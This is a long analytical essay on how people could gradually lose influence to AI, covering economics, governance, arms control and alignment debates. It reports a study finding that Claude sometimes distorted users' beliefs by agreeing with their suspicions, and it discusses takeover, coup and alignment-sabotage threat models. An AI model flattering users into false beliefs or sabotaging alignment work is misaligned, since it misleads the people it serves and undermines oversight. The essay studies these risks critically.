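In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above nature,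 or draft a public comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered in this sense.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

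Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. Even low rates can affect many people when a chatbot is widely used. If it had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 of them.

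About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In the more serious cases, users often asked for the help that put them at risk. Some asked for complete scripts for messages to partners and relatives, sent them unchanged and came back for the next one. A few regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". Distorted beliefs mostly arose because Claude agreed with what users already suspected, and much less often because it made something up.

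Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't be the whole explanation. But the people giving ratings may have changed. For instance, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer users may have rated it to complain about them, which would make the other problems look more common.

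Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment, and to those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted. People apparently don't mind being misled if they don't notice, so a company that trained its models on such ratings might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, and 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring answers barely changed how common such replies were. So Anthropic's training didn't seem to reward the behaviour strongly, but it didn't reliably discourage it either.

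The study is good evidence that some people hand over personal decisions when nothing forces them to. It is much weaker evidence that humanity is losing influence, because someone who lets Claude write a break-up message can still vote, strike or change jobs. It also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation in isolation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that personal reliance on AI could weaken humanity's influence through work. If people who rely heavily on AI outcompete people who don't, more of the economy's output may reflect values that nobody really holds. They didn't test this.

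### Lobbying by those who profit

Companies that profit from delegation pressure legislators, who may lose donations or face a well-funded opponent if they resist. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often beat much larger ones. Suppose that each year a rule about automated decisions would be worth $50 to each of 100 million people and would cost five companies $800 million each. The public would gain $5 billion and the companies would lose $4 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has reason to spend many millions of dollars fighting it, while a citizen with only $50 at stake has no reason to spend more than a few hours defending it.

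Lobbying seems to have delayed and weakened AI regulation in California without preventing it. In 2024, the state's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom's stated reason was that the bill singled out large models whether or not people used them for anything risky, so the veto alone isn't proof that lobbying worked. A year later he signed a lighter law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By then, AI investors and executives had promised more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to the industry.

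### Short-sighted governments and the "policy myopia" model

Voters and the news also pressure elected officials to deal with whatever is most visible. A minister who spends money preventing a flood has less to show for it than one who rebuilds a flooded town, because the protected town looks the same as before.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AGI could turn this ordinary failing into a permanent loss of control. AI systems that select news for attention would make every crisis look more urgent. Governments would rely on AI to respond quickly, their own experts would leave or lose their skills, and officials would then have to rely on AI even more. Sahoo builds a simple model of this with three main variables:

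- *C* is human capacity, meaning how well an institution's people can challenge and change what AI recommends.
- *D* is delegation, the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation.
- *S* is salience, or how strongly AI systems amplify whatever is attracting attention.

Each year, capacity changes according to

*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − δ*D* − α*U*)

where *U* is 1 if people's capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Delegation rises when salience rises and when capacity falls, which closes the loop. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, drawing on studies of outsourcing and fading skills. An institution that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would lose 17% of its capacity each year, and would have about 6% left after 15 years.

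In the simulation, capacity falls below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Sahoo assumes that after that point, rebuilding human expertise would cost too much to compete with using the AI. Procedures for challenging AI decisions delay the point of no return to about 25 years. Separate, protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38, and only a much larger redesign of government lets capacity recover. The point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years if capacity declines more slowly, and after 8 to 12 if it declines faster.

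Sahoo's equation has no term for hiring, training or reform. The bracket can never be greater than 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, and any lasting delegation eventually takes it below any chosen threshold. Changing δ and α changes only the speed of the decline. Sahoo takes the fact that the decline always occurs as a sign that the result is robust, but the model assumes it. The equation also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the redesigned government.

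Sahoo also checks the idea against the US federal budget, where spending on prevention fell by 39% after inflation, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes this as a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because $150 billion was roughly 5% of the around $2.7 trillion the government spent in 2007. Even correct figures would come from one country before AGI, so they could show that governments neglect prevention but not that AI makes the neglect permanent. Sahoo acknowledges that evidence from a single country is limited, the rates are uncertain and real governments can change abruptly.

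Sahoo's practical suggestions are more useful than the simulation. Researchers could track how often officials challenge an AI recommendation and how long experts stay in prevention jobs. Sahoo also warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which a formal right of appeal makes delegation look accountable even though appeals almost never succeed. Governments could check for this now by publishing how many appeals against automated decisions succeed.

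### When has restraint held?

Whether a rule can relieve these pressures depends on how much someone gains by breaking it and how likely the others are to notice, as with the two insurers. Countries have tried to restrain several technologies, with very different results.

Countries did best with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, above all the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they have phased out about 99% of these substances. Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes soon became available. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then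 fell.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Verification is difficult because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and the work can be done in ordinary-looking buildings. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The convention has at least helped make these weapons disreputable, and no government admits to having them.

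Nuclear arms control has partly worked. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, held by only nine countries. Inspectors can visit the large plants usually needed to make bomb fuel, and satellites can photograph missile silos. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases and confirmed that a whole class of missiles had been destroyed. But verification couldn't stop countries from leaving agreements or letting them expire. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

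Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but a 2005 UN declaration against it wasn't binding, and a private clinic would be easy to hide. People have held back mainly because they have little to gain. Cloning often fails, most people find it repugnant, and no army or company falls behind by not doing it. Cloning is therefore a poor guide to AI, which many companies and armies badly want.

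Advanced AI is closest to the nuclear case, since the temptation is great and the largest data centres are hard to hide. But an agreement to keep people in charge would require verifying that a person really made each decision, which satellites can't show. Two armies could both have an officer approve every strike, even if one officer weighs the evidence and the other approves whatever the software recommends. To tell them apart, inspectors would need records of how long each decision took and how often the officer refused. A national regulator could demand such records from an insurer, and could easily spot an official who approved 400 refusals of benefits an hour, or one every nine seconds. Armies are much less likely to open their records to a rival.

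### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by then. The agreement fits the pattern for dangerous delegation, since neither country wanted software to make that decision anyway. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that two years had passed without official talks by the time Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

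Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, where they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. If the channel had existed in July, it isn't clear that Washington would have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

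Lonergan points out that these measures include no enforcement or verification and don't limit what either country can build. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, rather than arms control. Such steps could still prevent a malfunction from starting a war. But they don't reduce what a country gains by getting ahead, and the American government doesn't want them to grow into something stronger. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That position also makes the UN bodies that Glenn's panel proposed unlikely.

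At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump also said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

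That would go well beyond the agreement on nuclear weapons, because it would cover decisions where delegating might win a battle. But the word "major" could exclude most drones and missile defences, where the pressure to delegate is greatest. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Voice of America did not find the pledge in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

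The rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent is quoted as saying that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the pledge in writing and define "major".

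## Would people keep their influence once their work is no longer needed?

If no law or treaty stops companies and governments from automating, the economy may eventually be able to run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people largely because they need them, so they expect people to lose influence in such an economy. They argue that this need led even the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan to invest in education, which helped both become democracies within two generations.

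But institutions also look after people whose work they don't need. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments pay them pensions and are often afraid to cut those pensions. Pensioners keep their votes, savings and legal rights when they stop working. Still, they live among relatives who work and politicians who expect to retire, so we can't infer from their case what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

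### How much the American economy still depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues start from two figures for the United States. The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, is about 60%, and they describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

The official measure of the labour share, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026)). It had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026)), and was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 (Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026)). Another measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the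 third quarter of 2025 (Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026)) and to 49.6% a year later (Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026)).

AI can't explain most of this decline, which began long before people used chatbots at work. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, argues that labour's share, correctly measured, hasn't fallen at all since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He excludes customs duties, which have surged recently and count towards the value of business output but go to neither workers nor owners. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, though there were signs of it replacing younger and less experienced ones. Shareholders also don't receive everything that workers lose. *The false panic over workers' declining share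 of income*, by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, points out that national income has many other categories, and that households receive some of them.

Consumer spending has hardly changed as a share of GDP. It was 67.6% in the third quarter, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026), so households as a group have kept spending out of dividends, pensions, government payments and loans. But this share is a poor measure of people's influence. In 1944 it was below half because the government was rationing goods and buying weapons, yet the government needed Americans' work more than at almost any other time, and they still held a presidential election that year.

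### Richer, with less to bargain with

Suppose AI expands an economy's output from 100 to 1,000, while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages then fall from 60 to 50, and the other 950 goes to whoever owns the machines, land and companies. If the government taxes that income at 20% and pays the proceeds to people who live by working, they receive another 190.

| | Before AI | After AI, no tax | After AI, 20% tax |
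|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Payments from the state | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| Wages plus payments | 60 | 50 | 240 |
| Share of output | 60% | 5% | 24% |

With the tax, people are four times as rich as they were, if prices stay the same. But almost four-fifths of their income now depends on a decision the government can reverse. If it cut the tax to 5%, their income would drop from 240 to 97.5, and going on strike would do little to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Redistribution solves the economic problem by making people rely on the state, which gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

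The owners keep 760 after tax, so they could still have a great deal of influence even if everyone else had lost theirs.

The labour share is only a rough guide to bargaining power. In late 1978, strikes by Iran's oil workers, a tiny part of the workforce, cut off most of the Shah's export income and helped bring him down. With a labour share of 5%, people could still have a lot of leverage if their work included running the power stations, but they would have almost none if they only did work that others could easily do without, such as teaching yoga.

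### What economic models of AGI say about wages

A labour share of 5% isn't an extreme assumption by the standards of recent models. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo separates work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy, from work that isn't, which might include some of the arts. Computers take over all the essential work, while people may keep some of the rest. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. For example, if a machine can do an accountant's work for $4 an hour, an employer who cares only about the result won't pay an accountant $5.

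In this model, labour's share of income approaches zero even if wages hold up, because output keeps growing with computing power while the number of people doesn't. The title means that the economy would be almost unaffected if people stopped working.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) focuses more on how wages change during the transition. At first, automation can raise wages. Machines make some things very cheap, and the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, so employers pay more for them. Later, so few of these tasks remain that workers crowd into them and wages collapse, which can happen before machines can do everything. Rising wages in the 2020s or 2030s would therefore be weak evidence that people's work will stay valuable. In another scenario, enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, and wages keep rising.

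Ownership also matters much more in these models. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that once machines fully replace labour, wealth will become more and more unequal unless governments tax capital heavily. Today a rich family that wants more output from its factories has to hire people, which pushes wages up and returns down. If robots could do all the work, the family could buy more of them instead. Trammell and Patel think the tax would need international agreement, since owners could otherwise move their capital to whichever country taxed it least.

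All of these results assume that machines can do nearly all work, and they leave out customers who want their nurse or priest to be human. They also leave out politics, so a model with a labour share of zero doesn't imply anything about who wins elections.

### The "intelligence curse"

In a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work gains from schools, roads, fair courts and a safety net that lets someone risk starting a business. If its money came from taxing a few AI companies, the same spending would bring in nothing. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse".

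The essays take the name from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up poorer and worse governed than their neighbours. Many of these countries are rentier states, which get most of their income from selling such resources and little from taxing their citizens' work. The essays argue that even if parents always want human teachers, parents without jobs couldn't pay them, and the state would have no economic reason to.

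Drago and Laine also suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies). A sign of the curse would be government budgets starting to look like those of Norway, where about 30% of revenue comes from oil, or Saudi Arabia, where about 75% does. This indicator is sensible and easier to check than anything about culture or influence, but it shows only that the incentive is changing, not that governments are acting on it.

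### Do oil states neglect their people?

Autocrats with large resource incomes differ in how well they provide for their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison is partly unfair because Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began only in the 1990s, but the country had still done very little with the money by 2010.

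Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of rebellion. Oman's rulers faced an armed revolt in the province of Dhofar, so they had reason to buy the population's loyalty with clinics and schools. Omanis got hospitals, but the sultan still ruled by decree. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the mistake matters because the Gulf monarchies are the best real example of people who are well off but have little political influence.

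Researchers have argued for 25 years about whether oil also prevents democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data from 113 countries and found that oil exporters were more authoritarian than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that the countries that found or relied on oil might have been autocracies anyway. They followed each country over a much longer period, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm does appear in Haber and Menaldo's data from about 1980 onwards, after many governments had nationalised their oil industries and started to collect the profits themselves.

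If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the money, which is also the idea behind the intelligence curse. But the dispute is about average effects, and even the studies that find an effect don't find that oil alone determines what happens to a country. Masi and Ricciuti reported in 2019 that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

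Some direct evidence supports the link between taxes and influence. In an experiment Laura Paler published in 2013, people in an Indonesian district were more willing to monitor the local government if they had been led to think about the taxes they paid rather than the government's income from natural resources. The experiment measured what people did in one district over a short time, so it supports the mechanism but does not establish how strong it is.

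Norway is the usual exception. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for more than half a century when it found oil. It put the profits into a fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and under a rule adopted in 2001 and later tightened, governments may spend only about the fund's expected return. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The intelligence curse* complains that Norway and Congo, the essays' example of failure, differ in too many ways for anyone to conclude that institutions made the difference. That's fair, but a larger problem with using Norway as reassurance is that its government still needed its people when it resisted the temptation of easy money. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes, and most of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil.

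### Where AI differs from oil

Some differences make AI look more dangerous than oil. Oil states need engineers, dockers and soldiers, and the Shah fell partly because his workers and soldiers wouldn't cooperate. Advanced AI could do those jobs as well, and the same systems could spot a rebellion like the one in Dhofar before it started, so the fear that made Oman's rulers generous might disappear. Oil also runs out or loses its value, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries. And oil states sell to countries full of paid workers, but if every country automated, there would be no such customers.

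Other differences point the opposite way. Oil is profitable because it is scarce and found only in certain places, whereas AI models are easy to copy and several companies now sell very good ones. In the speech Reuters reports, Barr said that if this competition lasts, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", with gains spread as widely as the internet's. A government would then have no concentrated source of revenue like oil, and would still have to tax millions of businesses and their customers. But the profits might instead move to chips, electricity and land, which are harder to copy. Barr didn't claim to know which would happen.

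The analogy also assumes that people own and control AI. The same LessWrong reader finds it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving, with a handful of people still safely in charge of it. If AI systems had goals of their own, they might be a bigger problem than the government's incentives.

### Could people live off what they own?

One answer is that people don't need wages if they own the machines. Every citizen could live off investments, as some retired people do. In the example above, if everyone owned an equal part of everything, they would share the whole 950.

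They don't start from there. The poorer half of American households owns only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth. If income from capital followed the same pattern, that half would get about 24 of the 950. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that such gaps could become permanent. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get ahead by working hard, and if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return. A family a thousand times richer than its neighbour would then always be a thousand times richer.

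Giving everyone shares would help, but people might not keep them. In the early 1990s Russia gave each citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. A fund that people can't sell would avoid this, but somebody would have to be in charge of it.

Beren Millidge makes a deeper objection in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Even if humanity began with all the capital, he argues, it would lose its position in a fast-growing AI economy, without any violence, much as Europe's landed aristocracy did in the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the wealth and controlled parliaments, and the new factories and railways needed investment on a huge scale. They still ended up as minor players. Millidge thinks the reasons would apply again:

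- The valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and could change again to things that hardly exist yet.
- Nobody can buy a share of everything, because the fastest growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't invest in.
- Investors can't tell in advance what a new venture is worth, so some of the gains always go to whoever runs it.
- Those gains compound, and the original owners' share keeps shrinking.
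- Shareholders have little control over managers even now, and would have less over AI managers who were faster and better informed.

Millidge says that if even 1% of the value leaked to newcomers, the owners' share would eventually shrink to almost nothing. That is true in the very long run, but the speed depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, and at each doubling the original owners lose some fraction of their gains to newcomers, who keep all of their own. If the fraction is 1%, the original owners still have 95% of the economy at the end. If it is 50%, which is closer to what Millidge thinks happens in practice, they have under 6%. They would still be almost 58 times as rich as when they began, and he agrees that people might live very well while their share shrank.

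The aristocrats lost out to other human beings, however, and AI systems can't legally own anything at present. A law that kept it that way would formally stop wealth from passing to AI systems. It would do less to limit the managers' control, since people can own a company without knowing what it is doing. Millidge proposes preventing the creation of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently, which he thinks there is little commercial reason to build. He also expects human political power to outlast human economic power. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* accepts nearly all of this but asks why a peaceful loss of power should count as bad, which is a question about values that forecasts can't answer.

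### Taxing AI when wages disappear

Governments that depend on taxing wages would have to find something else to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when labour gets 60% of income, and 4.9% of GDP when labour gets 5%.

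Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a "token tax", a percentage surcharge on AI use. Companies already bill for this use by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token count, or apply a standard rate if they couldn't. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so even a country with no data centres would get revenue. A tax on AI companies' profits would instead go mostly to the United States and China, or to whichever tax haven the companies chose.

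The proposal exempts AI services sold by one business to another, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI might therefore pay no tax on it, so the tax would do little to discourage employers from replacing workers. The paper acknowledges that people who run models on their own computers would be hard to tax. The tax is also meant only for a stage when people earn little but still account for most consumption. If machines came to account for most consumption too, Korinek and Lockwood's analysis implies taxing the machines' capital directly.

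No tax removes people's dependence on the state's goodwill. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and it is one of the state's most popular policies. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget crisis, vetoed about half of the money for it. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the dividend had to compete for funds like any other spending. But Alaskans could still vote. In 2018 the governor, trailing in the polls, gave up his campaign for re-election, and voters chose a successor who had promised to restore the full dividend.

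### Rights that don't rest on work

Alaska's voters had this power because the right to vote doesn't depend on having a job. Most democracies dropped property and tax qualifications for voting long ago, so in law a citizen whose work is worthless has the same vote as anyone else. This is the best reason to doubt that institutions serve people only because they need them. None of the evidence from pensioners and oil states refutes the weaker claim that being needed protects people, and that no society has yet tried going without that protection.

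A constitution could strengthen people's rights by guaranteeing each citizen a fixed share of the income from AI, so that a government with a bare majority couldn't cut it in a bad year. It could also bar AI companies from funding election campaigns. Norway's history suggests adopting these protections early, before the money arrives and while workers can still pressure the government by striking.

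Somebody has to enforce a constitution, though, and an automated state might have few people left who could refuse an unlawful order. A guaranteed income would be much safer if people still staffed the courts, police and election offices, even if this was less efficient, than if the government's own software controlled whether judges' orders were carried out.

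## Would well-aligned AI prevent the loss?

Putting software in charge of enforcing court orders would be less worrying if the software reliably did what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system served its operator well. Ryan Greenblatt and Tom Davidson doubt this, though both take other AI dangers very seriously. Greenblatt helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Davidson co-wrote a warning about AI-enabled coups with two others.

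### The case that alignment would be enough

Greenblatt assumes "single-single alignment", in which an AI system faithfully serves one person or organisation and costs little more than a system that doesn't. A minister or shareholder could then ask their AI how a proposed change would affect their power. If the AI answered that they would lose all of it, they would choose something else. Shareholders gain nothing by being powerless or dead, so they would vote to keep control of their companies. If a few organisations went astray anyway, everyone else could take them to court.

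Greenblatt thinks this would work even if people didn't cooperate, because ordinary selfishness would be enough. He expects cooperation to matter for other dangers and worries that a few people could use AI to seize power, but he doubts that everyone would lose it.

Another participant in the exchange answered with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and only the stronger survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Team A wins, but by then its people no longer run it.

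Greenblatt replied that B's AI could compete just as hard as A's and still let people decide how to use what it gained. B's only extra expense would be keeping its people alive, and he put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of today's world output. That is roughly $140 per person per year, enough for little more than bulk grain. As a critic pointed out, maintaining people's current living standards would cost far more, though the share of output required would shrink as the economy grew.

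He also worked out what would happen if alignment were still unsolved and two AI companies, A and B, were in a winner-take-all race. B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. It spends one month on safety work, which has a 50% chance of succeeding. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 1/3. B's people therefore end up in control with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, compared with 1/2 if alignment were already solved.

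Greenblatt treats safety as a one-time loss for B, while his critics expect the loss to recur. If one of two equal economies gives up 10% of its size to keep people in charge, and both then grow at the same rate, it keeps 47% of their combined size indefinitely. If it instead falls 1% further behind every year, its share drops to 27% after a century and below 1% after five centuries. An honest AI might offer its owner a similar choice by proposing a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner who accepted seven such offers in a row would have less than a 50% chance of still being in charge.

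Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* covers the economy, culture and the state. Davidson points to ownership and taxes, which the previous section discussed. He also argues that competition gives nobody a reason to let AI systems own themselves, because an investor can compete by letting an AI make as much money as possible, unsupervised, and keeping the profits.

AI systems might produce most culture, but people with money would still decide what to pay for. Davidson expects people who consumed harmful material to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copied those who were flourishing. He also can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose their power, because they would have truthful advisers far cleverer than themselves, a strong motive to listen, and so few rivals that they could make a deal with them.

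Davidson also doubts that AI would stay only slightly misaligned for long. Reasonably well-aligned systems could spend years improving the alignment of their successors. Badly misaligned ones might sabotage that work, but that would be the takeover scenario again. A gradual loss would also give people time to see what was happening and respond, so he thinks much of the research can wait.

Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. He had spent a couple of days on the question and called his notes very rough. His figure is also only a ratio, so someone who put each of the other dangers at 30% would still put this one at about 3%, which isn't negligible. One of Kulveit's co-authors similarly objected that a danger needn't be as likely as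 takeover to deserve attention.

### Aligned to whom?

Kulveit first replies that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad, Kulveit thinks people could still lose their influence, and not only to a small elite. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection, he agrees that the danger disappears, but hardly anyone is building that. Davidson said he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment even under the first definition, so their disagreement is not only about definitions.

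Their main disagreement is about who gives the instructions. Kulveit expects institutions to deploy most of the important systems and align them with their own institutional interests. If the US government's AI served the government as a whole, officials might end up merely approving its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist that. He thinks chief executives and prime ministers already often serve the organisations they are supposed to direct.

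Kulveit uses Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, to show that formal power can become empty. Medieval kings had a real say over customs duties and could spend the money. Today's king has neither power, though officials still collect taxes in his name. A reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown after defying Parliament. The example shows that a king can keep his title after losing the power that came with it, but that power went to other people, many of whom had fought for it.

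Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice that their AI was serving the institution at their expense and change its instructions. He also asks why a system aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its citizens. Kulveit's account needs a better answer to this. One possibility is that officials share the authority to change the system and can't agree on a replacement.

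### Would anyone take the advice?

Leaders already ignore good advisers and appoint bad ones. Kulveit imagines an AI that politely tells someone they are losing their influence and that the government needs massive reform. The AI then explains that helping them destabilise the government would be illegal, and offers mental-health advice instead.

A deeper problem is that people want incompatible things. Someone may want to keep their influence but not want to hear that their favourite policy is giving it away. An AI that doesn't tell them is serving them in one sense, even if they later regret not being told. Developers could build systems that favour people's more considered wishes, but the developers would then be deciding which wishes count, and the AI would be steering its users towards those wishes.

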